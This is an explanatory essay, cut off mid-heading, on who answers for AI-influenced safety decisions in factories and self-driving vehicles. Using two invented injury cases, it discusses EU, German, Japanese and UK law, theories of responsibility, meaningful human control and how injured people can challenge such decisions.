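# Named accountability and the right to challenge AI-influenced safety decisions in industry and vehicles

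## What an AI-influenced safety decision is and who takes part in it

Factories, chemical plants and vehicles have safety devices, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses it, a valve that closes when pressure rises, or a brake. For a long time, simple hardware or fixed rules triggered these devices. Machine-learning software, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, now does some of that work. It detects people near robots, predicts where pedestrians will walk, and warns control-room staff when a reactor is drifting out of range.

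An AI-influenced safety decision is an action or omission affecting physical safety that an AI system makes, recommends or shapes. A car that brakes by itself makes one. An alarm system that advises a plant operator to close a valve recommends one, and the operator may refuse. Shaping is harder to spot. For example, software that ranks two hundred alarms and puts the important one on the second screen shapes what the operator does without giving advice. The definition includes omissions because protective systems often fail by doing nothing.

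When such a decision injures someone, the first question is who must explain it and bear the consequences. Some people would hold the person at the controls answerable, others the company or a named individual inside it, and others would drop blame and concentrate on compensation and investigation. The second question is how the injured person can dispute the decision. Either affected people can bring challenges themselves, or bodies that act for them can carry out inspections.

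### Two invented cases

In the robot case, an unfenced industrial arm lifts castings onto a conveyor in a parts factory. Ceiling cameras film the floor around it, and a detector gives each frame a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person. The detector is a neural network that a supplier trained on pictures of people in factories. At 0.5 or above, the safety controller slows the arm to a crawl. For months the detector has also given high scores to stacked crates and hanging overalls, so the arm has slowed dozens of times a shift when nobody was there. The supplier retrains the network to cut these false alarms, and the robot's manufacturer sends out the new version as a routine update. A maintenance contractor installs it on a Sunday night, walks upright through the zone, sees the arm slow and signs off the job. On Tuesday a worker kneels by the conveyor to free a jammed strap. The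 new network scores her at 0.31, so the controller receives no detection and the arm hits her at full speed, breaking her shoulder.

In the car case, a driverless taxi with one passenger comes up behind a delivery van that blocks its lane. The software sends a query to a remote assistant, an employee in an operations centre who can approve a route for a stuck vehicle but cannot steer or brake it. She approves a path around the van. The car follows it and returns to 40 kilometres an hour. A man carrying a large flat box steps off the kerb. Lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and cameras detect him at once, but for 0.9 seconds the classification software labels him a roadside sign. Because signs do not move, the forecasting software predicts no crossing and the planning software holds the speed. Then the label changes to "pedestrian" and the car brakes hard. During those 0.9 seconds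 the car has travelled ten metres, slightly more than it needs for a hard stop on a dry road. It hits the man and breaks his leg.

Both chains run from a sensor to a classification, then to a rule or plan, and then to a motor or brake. Many people set them up beforehand.

| Party | Robot case | Car case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Retrained the detector, with few pictures of kneeling people | Trained the classifier, with few examples of people half hidden by what they carry |
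| Manufacturer | Built the arm and its controller; sent out the update as routine | Built the vehicle; chose how cautiously it treats an uncertain object |
| Integrator | Joined arm, cameras and conveyor into one installation; set the 0.5 threshold; left out a fence | Fitted the self-driving system to the vehicle and matched it to the brakes |
| Site or fleet operator | Employs the worker; complained about false stops; accepted the update | Runs the taxi service; chose the streets and hours |
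| Maintainer | Installed the update; tested it standing up | Cleaned and calibrated the sensors |
| Remote assistant | None | Approved the path around the van |
| Regulator and assessors | Set the rules for machines; may have examined the design or visited the site | Permitted the vehicle type and the service |
| Injured person | Had no say in the update | Had no dealings with any of the others |

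### Which EU rules reach the robot and the car

Neither machine falls under the main body of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Annex I of the act divides regulated products into two lists. AI that serves as a safety component in a Section A product can carry the act's full duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, logging and human oversight. For Section B products, only a few of the act's articles apply, and the main requirements have to come through the law on that product. Cars have been in Section B from the start, and the act affects them by amending the vehicle-approval regulations, which are listed in its full title in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament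 and of the Council* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. As a result, the European Commission must now write requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own high-risk duties start on the same day for Section A products, and on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its Annex III. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) gives traffic management as an example of these uses. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body on occupational risks. The briefing lists a vision system for detecting humans among the devices concerned.

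Agence Europe reported that the move was a German demand and a sticking point in the negotiations. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them, and adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus requires the Commission's new machinery rules to reflect the act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. This list leaves out the act's article on deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as the factory in the robot case. The act's right to lodge a complaint is also not among the articles that still apply to Section B products, so the injured worker would have to look for a way to complain under machinery, labour or civil law.

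The detector counts as a safety component, even though the update was meant to raise output. The amended act excludes AI used solely for performance optimisation, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The detector's purpose is to slow the arm near people, so it falls outside the exclusion, and its failure would endanger them in any case. A separate program that only chose the order in which to lift the castings would be harder to classify.

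### Four senses of "responsible"

Every party in the table could be called responsible for the injury, but each in a different sense. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the widest kind. A party has it if its conduct was a cause of the outcome, even if it was not the only cause or the main one. They suggest the NESS test, under which conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The retrained network, the 0.5 threshold, the missing fence, the upright test and the kneeling worker were together enough to produce the injury. If the contractor had knelt for the test instead, seen the arm carry on and restored the old version, the remaining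 conditions would not have been enough. So the contractor's test was a cause, and so were the integrator's threshold and the developer's choice of pictures. Software can also be a cause in this sense.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues give four criteria for assigning a role properly: the assignment should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. The contractor's job sheet might fail two of these. "Check safety function after update" does not specify which postures to try, and an instruction to have the line running by six in the morning makes a thorough check harder.

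Legal liability means that a person can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. Under the common law, which the framework follows, a crime usually requires a prohibited act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge. Negligence, the most common civil claim, requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Two other doctrines matter for machines. Strict liability for defective products applies without proof of carelessness, and vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's civil wrong.

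Judging moral responsibility takes two steps. An outcome is morally attributable to someone who caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. That person deserves blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. Porter and colleagues call this second step "moral accountability", which is narrower than the institutional accountability defined below.

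Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both liability and moral attributability, and a legal duty as necessary for liability, but neither as sufficient. Vicarious liability fits the scheme loosely, since the employer is liable for something the employee did. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it has no duties and cannot be liable or blamed, because it is neither a legal person nor, in their view, a moral agent. An inquiry into liability or blame therefore cannot stop at the system's output. They mark machine outputs with a star, so the detector's silence is an omission\*, while the contractor's failure to kneel is an omission.

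Their own worked example is an invented collision at sea. A remote operator ashore sees that a crewless cargo ship is on course to hit another vessel, but the data link drops before she can act. The ship switches to autonomous operation, but salt has coated its camera lenses and the software fails to classify the other vessel in time. The ships collide, and several of the other vessel's crew die. Porter and colleagues map the causes first, then add duties, then liability and blame. They assume that six parties have legal duties: the communications provider, the remote operator, the owner, the shipbuilder, the sensor maker and the technology company behind the collision-avoidance system.

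The remote assistant in the car case can be assessed in the same order. Her approval was a cause, because without it the taxi would still have been behind the van when the man crossed. Her role was to judge whether the path was passable. She could not brake and had little reason to expect a man with a box further on, so the control and knowledge conditions for blame seem weak. A public account stating only that "a human approved the manoeuvre" would correctly identify a cause but would be misleading about her role and whether she was to blame.

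### Accountability, contestability and delegated auditability

Accountability is the duty of one party to explain its conduct to another, which can judge it and impose consequences. Scholars have not agreed on a definition. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that counted 113 different conceptions in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. The paper still finds a common core, in which one party gives an account to another in three phases. The giver provides information, the receiver asks questions and the giver defends its conduct in a debate, and the receiver then passes judgment. The paper lists several possible outcomes besides punishment, including putting the error right, paying compensation, and changing procedures so that the failure does not recur. If the robot's manufacturer sends the factory a two-page incident summary and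 the matter ends there, only the first phase has taken place.

A named party is a person or company that the law or a record identifies in advance as the one who must account for a decision. Naming a party does not determine who receives that account. In both invented cases, an employer, an insurer or a public authority is likely to receive it before the injured person does.

Contestability is the practical ability to dispute a decision and have it reviewed or corrected, or be compensated for it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of written submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, identifies four things that policy has to settle beforehand: what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable for the decision, and what kind of review follows. The submissions supported letting lawyers, government and other groups bring a challenge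 for someone who lacks the ability or the money. Much of the writing on contestability concerns decisions such as a refused loan, which a second official can review and reverse. In physical safety, a person has no time to appeal in the half-second before a robot arm strikes, so the dispute has to come either afterwards, over cause and compensation, or much earlier, over the design. The factory's workers, for example, might have objected to the update before the contractor installed it if someone had told them about it.

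A pedestrian is in a worse position than a worker because he has signed no agreement and does not know which company trained the classifier. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of documents about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), found that effects on third parties were plainly visible in 30 of them. Those documents rarely gave the third party notice, standing to complain or a way to challenge the act. The study covers software agents, not vehicles, but its explanation applies to both. The person who permits the system to act is often not the person who needs a remedy.

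Delegated auditability is an arrangement in which a body with rights of access inspects a system for people who cannot inspect it themselves. The phrase is descriptive, not a settled legal term, but "auditability" alone has a firmer meaning. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. No one may be able to say why the detector's neural network scored a kneeling worker at 0.31, but an inspector can put kneeling dummies in front of the cameras, read the logs and ask what the developer tested before release. The inspecting body may also review a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

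Access to confidential information separates auditing from ordinary outside criticism. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compared audit systems in other industries and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get this information. It also found that accreditation existed wherever the inspected company picks and pays its third-party auditor. Outside auditors of AI products had struggled to get comparable access.

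An audit can achieve its purpose and still give the injured person no means of challenging the decision. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) proposes asking who can invoke each instrument that governs a system, and cites a study of Canada's federal AI register that found it made systems visible without making them contestable. The same question applies to the two cases. If only the manufacturer and the authority can start an inspection of the detector, and only they can read the result, the worker has someone to protect her but cannot bring a challenge herself.

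### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the phrase "many hands" from political science into computing. She argued that accountability was eroding as societies came to depend on computers, and she described four barriers to it. The first was that so many people build a system that no single person seems accountable for it. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. All four appear in the robot case. The developer removed false alarms that customers had complained about, the manufacturer passed on a version with better average accuracy, the contractor followed the job sheet, and the factory accepted an update from a reputable supplier. Each has a fair excuse that shifts responsibility to one of the others.

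Agentic systems, in which software plans and acts over many steps, add to the list of participants. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) observes that outcomes in these systems often result from interactions among models, tools, memory, policies and human operators, so it treats tamper-evident logs and clear boundaries of responsibility as engineering requirements.

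The problem of many hands arises when too many parties could be held responsible. Several may each meet the conditions for liability, and courts are used to dividing damages among defendants. It is harder to prove who did what, and to blame any one person fairly for a small contribution.

The responsibility gap is the claim that there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Its classic statement is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). On the traditional view, the operator answers for a machine as long as it behaves as the manual describes. If the brakes fail without warning, the operator is excused for lacking control, and attention moves to the maker. Matthias argued that neither maker nor operator can, even in principle, predict how a learning machine will behave, so neither can fairly be held responsible or liable. Society must then give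 up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that "cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument as one of degree, in which the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for what it does.

How far Matthias's argument applies to the two cases depends on what "predict" means. The detector does not learn on the factory floor. Its behaviour changed once, on a Sunday night, when a contractor installed a version that people had built, tested and approved. Nobody could have predicted the score of 0.31 on that Tuesday, but the developer could foresee that a network retrained to raise fewer alarms might miss more people, and that people in factories kneel. Negligence and moral attributability both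 depend on whether someone could foresee that kind of harm, not the result for a particular frame. The argument is stronger for a machine that keeps learning in use, or one that plans in ways its makers never tested.

The main reply to Matthias is that the gap lies in how responsibility is allocated. People decide to build the system, release it, trust it with a task and leave out the fence, and a law or contract can attach a duty to each of those decisions. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly argues that ethical failures of AI are failures of governance, rooted in design choices and accountability arrangements, even where opacity makes attribution hard. An article on AIhub adds that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from the human decisions behind it. Porter and colleagues argue that liability and moral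 responsibility must trace back to people and institutions if responsibility is not to disappear.

The reply seems right about law and duty. A legislature can require the taxi company to compensate every pedestrian its cars hit without settling any philosophical question. The reply is less complete about blame. Philosophers have since divided Matthias's single gap into several, and the one he had in mind concerns culpability, meaning whether any human deserves blame for the outcome. Assigning a role can guarantee that someone explains what happened, pays for the harm and repairs it, but it cannot make that person culpable for something they had no way to foresee or prevent.

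The person given responsibility must also be able to fulfil it. Suppose the factory's procedures name the Sunday contractor as "responsible for detector safety". The contractor still cannot see the training pictures or change the threshold, and would lose the job for refusing the update.

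## The case for holding the operator or driver responsible

Many people who work with AI-influenced safety systems have more information and power than the Sunday contractor, who is a poor candidate for responsibility. For them, it is still natural to apply the traditional rule that whoever is at the controls is responsible for what the machine does.

The operator or driver often knows things that no sensor has registered. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a driver who starts her car's automatic parking, sees a group of preschool children approaching, and pauses the manoeuvre until they have passed. She is also the only person who can still stop the car, because the engineers who chose the training pictures finished their work long ago and nobody at the manufacturer can intervene.

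Holding people responsible also changes how they behave before anything goes wrong. A driver who expects to answer for a collision has a reason to watch the road, and a plant operator who must sign for each override has a reason to read the alarm first. Without that expectation, people who rely on computers to make decisions may feel less responsible for the results. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists this tendency among the dangers of automation.

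The last argument is about principle. If a person is responsible for every dangerous act, then someone has judged the act acceptable and can explain why. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take a strict version of this view, arguing that in high-risk operations, such as controlling a surgical robot, AI should only support human decisions. A rule this strict does not work for emergency braking, because a car that waited for permission would hit the pedestrian. Anyone who wants braking to stay under human control therefore needs a definition of control that does not require a human to approve each act.

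### Meaningful human control

That idea is usually called meaningful human control. Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but states and scholars still have not agreed on a definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, defined human control in a way that engineers could use for cars as well as weapons. They argued that someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. Their definition draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was the person's own. If a machine is part of that process, both requirements extend to the machine, which gives two necessary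 conditions for human control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. To make this testable, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. For a detector of people it yields two statements:

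- If nobody were in the zone, the detector would not report a person.
- If somebody were in the zone, the detector would report a person.

Both have to hold across many situations, including untested ones. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A probabilistic system can still satisfy the condition, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

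Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

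The pilot of an airliner with a collision-avoidance system is a harder case. In a split-second emergency, he should normally defer to the system, but he can override it, for example when the other aircraft's pilot is plainly ignoring his own system. Suppose the system leaves him unable to avoid a collision. If he could have checked for this problem before the flight, or had someone else check, and did neither, the responsibility traces back to that failure. If he did what he reasonably could and the designers or mechanics failed to do their part, it traces back to them. The paper concludes that operators have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

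Meaningful human control explains why an operator can answer for a machine that acts faster than she does, but neither of its conditions requires the responsible person to be an operator. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* quotes an expert who concluded that control remains meaningful if either the operator or the robot's designer can influence the situation. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* adds that when the purpose of human control is safety, only evidence about what works should determine whether the human makes the final decision, oversees the system, or just decides whether to deploy it. The case for holding the operator responsible therefore has to rest on facts about her job.

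### Operator contestability and the plant control room

An article in *AI and Ethics* (2025) set out the facts that matter in its account of operator contestability. The operator needs access to the reasons that count against the system's output, the authority to act on them, and the mental capacity to do so at the time. Operator contestability is separate from the injured person's ability to dispute a decision, and a system could provide either one without the other.

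An operator can have two kinds of reason to doubt a system's output. The first is evidence that the output is wrong, as when the panel shows an empty zone but she can see a colleague kneeling in it. The second is evidence only that the system is unreliable in this instance, because a lens is dirty or the training pictures contained few people in that posture. An operator who cannot check the facts independently depends entirely on the second kind, and she will have it only if somebody designed the system to provide it.

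A process plant can meet all three conditions. In an example from Herrmann, wear-monitoring software reports that a pump needs replacing because its pressure is fluctuating. Such software often raises false alarms when newly installed. The operator can reject the alert and keep a spare pump ready in case it was right. She can raise the threshold at which fluctuations count as a fault, for this case only. She can also check whether the higher threshold would have missed earlier alerts that proved correct, which gives her evidence for or against her own judgment. She needs an interface that shows the relevant part of the process, suggests possible interventions, and lets her start, end or undo one quickly. Herrmann also wants every intervention to expire automatically, so that the system reverts even if the operator forgets to switch it back.

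If that operator keeps the pump running without a spare and it bursts, holding her responsible seems fair, because she had the evidence, the right to decide and perhaps a whole day to think. The same reasoning covers an operator who declines advice to close a valve, as long as the display showed her the pressure trend and she had minutes, not seconds, to read it.

People use "override" both for rejecting a system's advice and for disabling an automatic shutdown, but the risks differ. An operator who rejects advice still has the shutdown as a backup, so a wrong judgment may lead only to some lost production. If she disables the shutdown, there may be nothing left to catch her mistake. A plant could reasonably let her reject advice alone but require a second signature to disable the shutdown, which would also make two people answerable for that decision.

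### What European, German and Japanese law ask of the person in charge

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

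Together, the two articles come close to covering the conditions of operator contestability. Article 14 deals with access to reasons and the means to act on them, and Article 26 deals with authority and part of capacity. Neither makes the overseer liable for an accident. They place duties on companies, but they also create a position whose holder a court, an employer or a prosecutor might later blame.

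The Digital Omnibus changed where Articles 14 and 26 apply but not their text. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the amendments in order and includes none to either article. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission may limit Article 14, but not Article 26, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly.

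The machinery rules that the European Union has ordered must reflect Article 14 but need not reflect Article 26. The manufacturer of a robot arm would therefore have to build it so that people can oversee it, but no AI-specific rule would require the factory to appoint a competent person with the authority to do so. The factory would still have to assess risks and train workers under general workplace-safety law.

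The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Article 4 used to require suppliers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it in any individual. The legislators said that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and added to compliance costs.

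German road law defines the responsible person much more narrowly. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, provided each has a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person able to deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data needed to assess it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger anyone. The supervisor must also deactivate the automated driving when the vehicle signals the need, respond to warnings about its technical condition, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself.

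The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor has approved if it would endanger other people. The implementing ordinance, as issued in 2022, required the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a comparable technician's qualification, as well as training from the manufacturer. The vehicle's keeper must take out liability insurance that also covers the supervisor.

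Japan opened its roads to driverless services on 1 April 2023 through a revision of its Road Traffic Act. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor for what the act calls specified automated operation. The supervisor either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely through video and sound equipment. If the monitoring equipment fails, the supervisor must end the automated operation at once. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and see that someone goes to the scene. The company must train its staff for these tasks.

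Each country's law gives the supervisor a list of tasks that a person can perform in the time available, rather than treating the supervisor as a remote driver. Most of these tasks begin with a signal. British law goes further for the user-in-charge, who is largely immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The task lists make the supervisor's role fairer, but they also limit what the supervisor can prevent. In the car case, the remote assistant received a signal about the van, and a German supervisor would have had to assess the route around it. The software sent no signal during the 0.9 seconds in which it labelled the man a roadside sign, because it had detected no problem, and a duty that begins with a signal does not help when the system fails to detect its own error.

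### Which conditions fail in the robot case

Suppose a line operator was standing at the control panel on the Tuesday, within reach of an emergency stop. Both that person and the contractor who tested the update could then count as operators.

| Condition | Line operator, Tuesday | Contractor, Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Access to reasons against the output | Might see the kneeling worker; the panel does not show that the detector has missed her | Knows the network is new; nobody has said that it saw few pictures of kneeling people |
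| Authority to act | Can press the emergency stop; cannot change the threshold | Can withhold the signature in theory, at the risk of losing the job |
| Mental capacity at the time | Has other work and well under a second once the arm fails to slow | Has several hours, under pressure to have the line running by six |

The line operator lacks the necessary access and capacity. Her authority to press a button is of little use when nothing indicates that she should press it. She might shout a warning if she happened to look up, but the factory cannot rely on that for protection. The contractor had enough time but lacked information and real authority.

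Tracking also fails, as Nozick's two statements show. The old network broke the first statement by reporting crates and overalls as people. Retraining fixed that but broke the second, because the new network failed to report a person who was there. This looked like an improvement to a production manager because the false stops ended. But the new version responded better to the factory's wish for output and worse to the worker's interest in not being hit, which is the reason that matters for a safety component.

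Whether tracing fails depends on what the developer could have understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know a machine's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the machine. The factory case fits this pattern closely. The developer knew which pictures it had used and assumed that the site would manage the remaining risk. The factory knew that it had to protect its workers and believed that the detector missed no one. If the developer could still have understood that customers would rely on the network to protect people, tracing succeeds and leads to the developer. Either way, it does not lead to the woman at the panel.

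### Oversight without the capacity for it

The table gives an example of a general objection to holding the operator responsible. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that laws such as the AI Act require oversight without ensuring that anyone is capable of it. People trust machines that have usually been right, and their attention fades when they only watch. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, participants in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Htin also cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots did not notice for several minutes that a faulty automatic throttle had left the engines unbalanced.

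If the law requires an overseer to do what people cannot reliably do, the overseer will almost inevitably breach it and take the blame for a failure of the system. Writers on automation call this position a moral crumple zone. Htin gives the example of the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona.

Trade unionists have a similar worry about ordinary workplaces. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine an experienced forklift driver whose new truck brakes by itself when it detects a likely collision. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes and the brake does not engage. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani conclude that accountability must stay with those who design, make and deploy such equipment. A driver who was speeding would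 still deserve some of the blame, but this hypothetical case shows how an operator can be left responsible and unable to explain what happened.

Defenders of the operator view can reply that an employer can give operators the capacity to intervene. A deployer can train people for failures as well as for normal running, and Htin points to American railway rules that already require training on the limits of automated train control. An interface can show when a model is working outside the range of its training data. An employer can also assign fewer machines to each person. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on AI agents, recommends giving someone oversight only if they also have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would add research into whether drivers can in practice do what a system requires of them, and new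 forms of licensing where they cannot.

Htin would enforce these duties through negligence law, using a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L (B < P × L). In an invented example, a kneeling test for the robot costs 40 euros of the contractor's time, and skipping it creates a 1-in-500 chance of an injury that costs 100,000 euros. The expected loss is 200 euros, so skipping the test is negligent. Paying someone to watch the arm through every shift might cost 150,000 euros a year, and that person would still react too slowly, so the line operator is not at fault under the formula. Htin observes that where a system detects things people cannot perceive, the burden of checking its output approaches infinity and the formula provides no usable standard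 for an overseer.

The reply is convincing when the operator has time. The pump operator already meets all three conditions. The contractor would have met them too, and could fairly have been held responsible for the result, if the release note had listed the gaps in the training pictures and the contractor had been given a paid hour for testing and a protected right to restore the old version.

The case for holding the operator or driver responsible is much weaker for failures that unfold in under a second. The panel could have shown the line operator that the score in the zone was 0.31, too high for an empty floor and too low to count as a person. But if the system can display an uncertain score, the integrator can also program the controller to slow the arm whenever one occurs, which would be quicker and would not depend on where she was looking.

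## The case for holding the company responsible

Failures that unfold in under a second often have causes that someone could have removed at a desk months earlier, as the integrator could have in the robot case. The main reason for holding a company responsible is that the people who could have removed those causes work for the companies that design and update the system.

A company can also see faults that no single user would recognise. Suppose a car's software dangerously mislabels a half-hidden pedestrian once every 2 million kilometres. A private driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year would meet the fault once in 133 years and would probably put it down to bad luck. A company that runs 1,000 taxis, each covering 80,000 kilometres a year, would meet it 40 times a year. It could find the pattern and correct every car with one update. But a bad update also goes to every car, which makes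 the company's mistakes worse.

The company also earns the revenue, can buy insurance and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. If a quarter of those 40 events injured someone, at an average cost of 150,000 euros, the injuries would cost 1.5 million euros a year. A company that had to pay this would have good reason to spend 1 million euros on a better classifier. It would have much less reason to do so if drivers or the injured bore the cost.

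Holding the company responsible also helps with the problem of many hands, at least within one firm. Suppose one engineer chose the training pictures, another ran the tests and a manager set the release date, and perhaps none of them did anything seriously wrong. A law can require the company to answer for their combined work without identifying an individual at fault.

### Britain's self-driving test

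The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* bases its scheme for road vehicles on this view. It followed a four-year review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. The scheme starts with a test that a vehicle must pass before responsibility for driving moves away from the person in the driver's seat.

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The transport secretary judges whether a vehicle satisfies the test in particular places and conditions. The Act's official explanatory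 notes give the example of a vehicle that can drive itself only on motorways in daylight.

Because of the part of the test about monitoring, a company that wants to sell a car whose occupant may look away has to accept responsibility for how the car drives. If the system is safe only while someone watches the road, the vehicle fails the test, the feature counts as driver assistance, and the driver remains responsible.

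The meaning of "acceptably safe" determines how demanding that responsibility is. The act requires a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, proposes to set the standard at that level and no higher. It argues that this is already above the standard of average driving, since the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought the standard too low for machines with such good sensors. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

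The draft describes the standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, rather than accident rates. This helps with accountability in practice because a regulator can compare how a company's car drove on a particular occasion with the description of good driving. An accident rate cannot show whether the car drove badly on that occasion.

### The self-driving entity and the licensed operator

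When the transport secretary authorises a vehicle, the authorisation lists each self-driving feature, how to switch it on and off, and where it may be used. Section 6 requires every authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) at all times. The ASDE has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to do the job.

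The ASDE's duty lasts as long as the vehicle's authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, explains that to pass the financial test, the ASDE needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator and pay any penalties. It might prove this with a bank balance, an overdraft facility or insurance. To prove competence, it might have to submit a safety management system that gives named roles clear responsibilities.

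Section 10 requires a public register of authorisations that records the identity of each ASDE. An authorisation takes effect only when it appears there, so no car can lawfully become self-driving before the public can find out who answers for it. In the car case, the injured man did not know which company had trained the classifier. With a register, he would not need to know, because he could look up the vehicle type and find the one company that answers for it.

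For vehicles that drive themselves for the whole journey with nobody on board who could take over, section 12 allows the government to license a second company, the no-user-in-charge operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns as examples of the operator's work. One company may hold both roles.

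The operator will often employ remote assistants like the one in the car case. The Department for Transport holds that the assistants' tasks should not be safety-critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If that assistant approves a path around a van and the car later fails to brake for a pedestrian, the braking is therefore the ASDE's responsibility. An operator may contract out maintenance or remote operations, but it remains legally responsible for overseeing the journey.

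The act also bans the obvious way to avoid the scheme. Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

### When the car breaks a traffic rule

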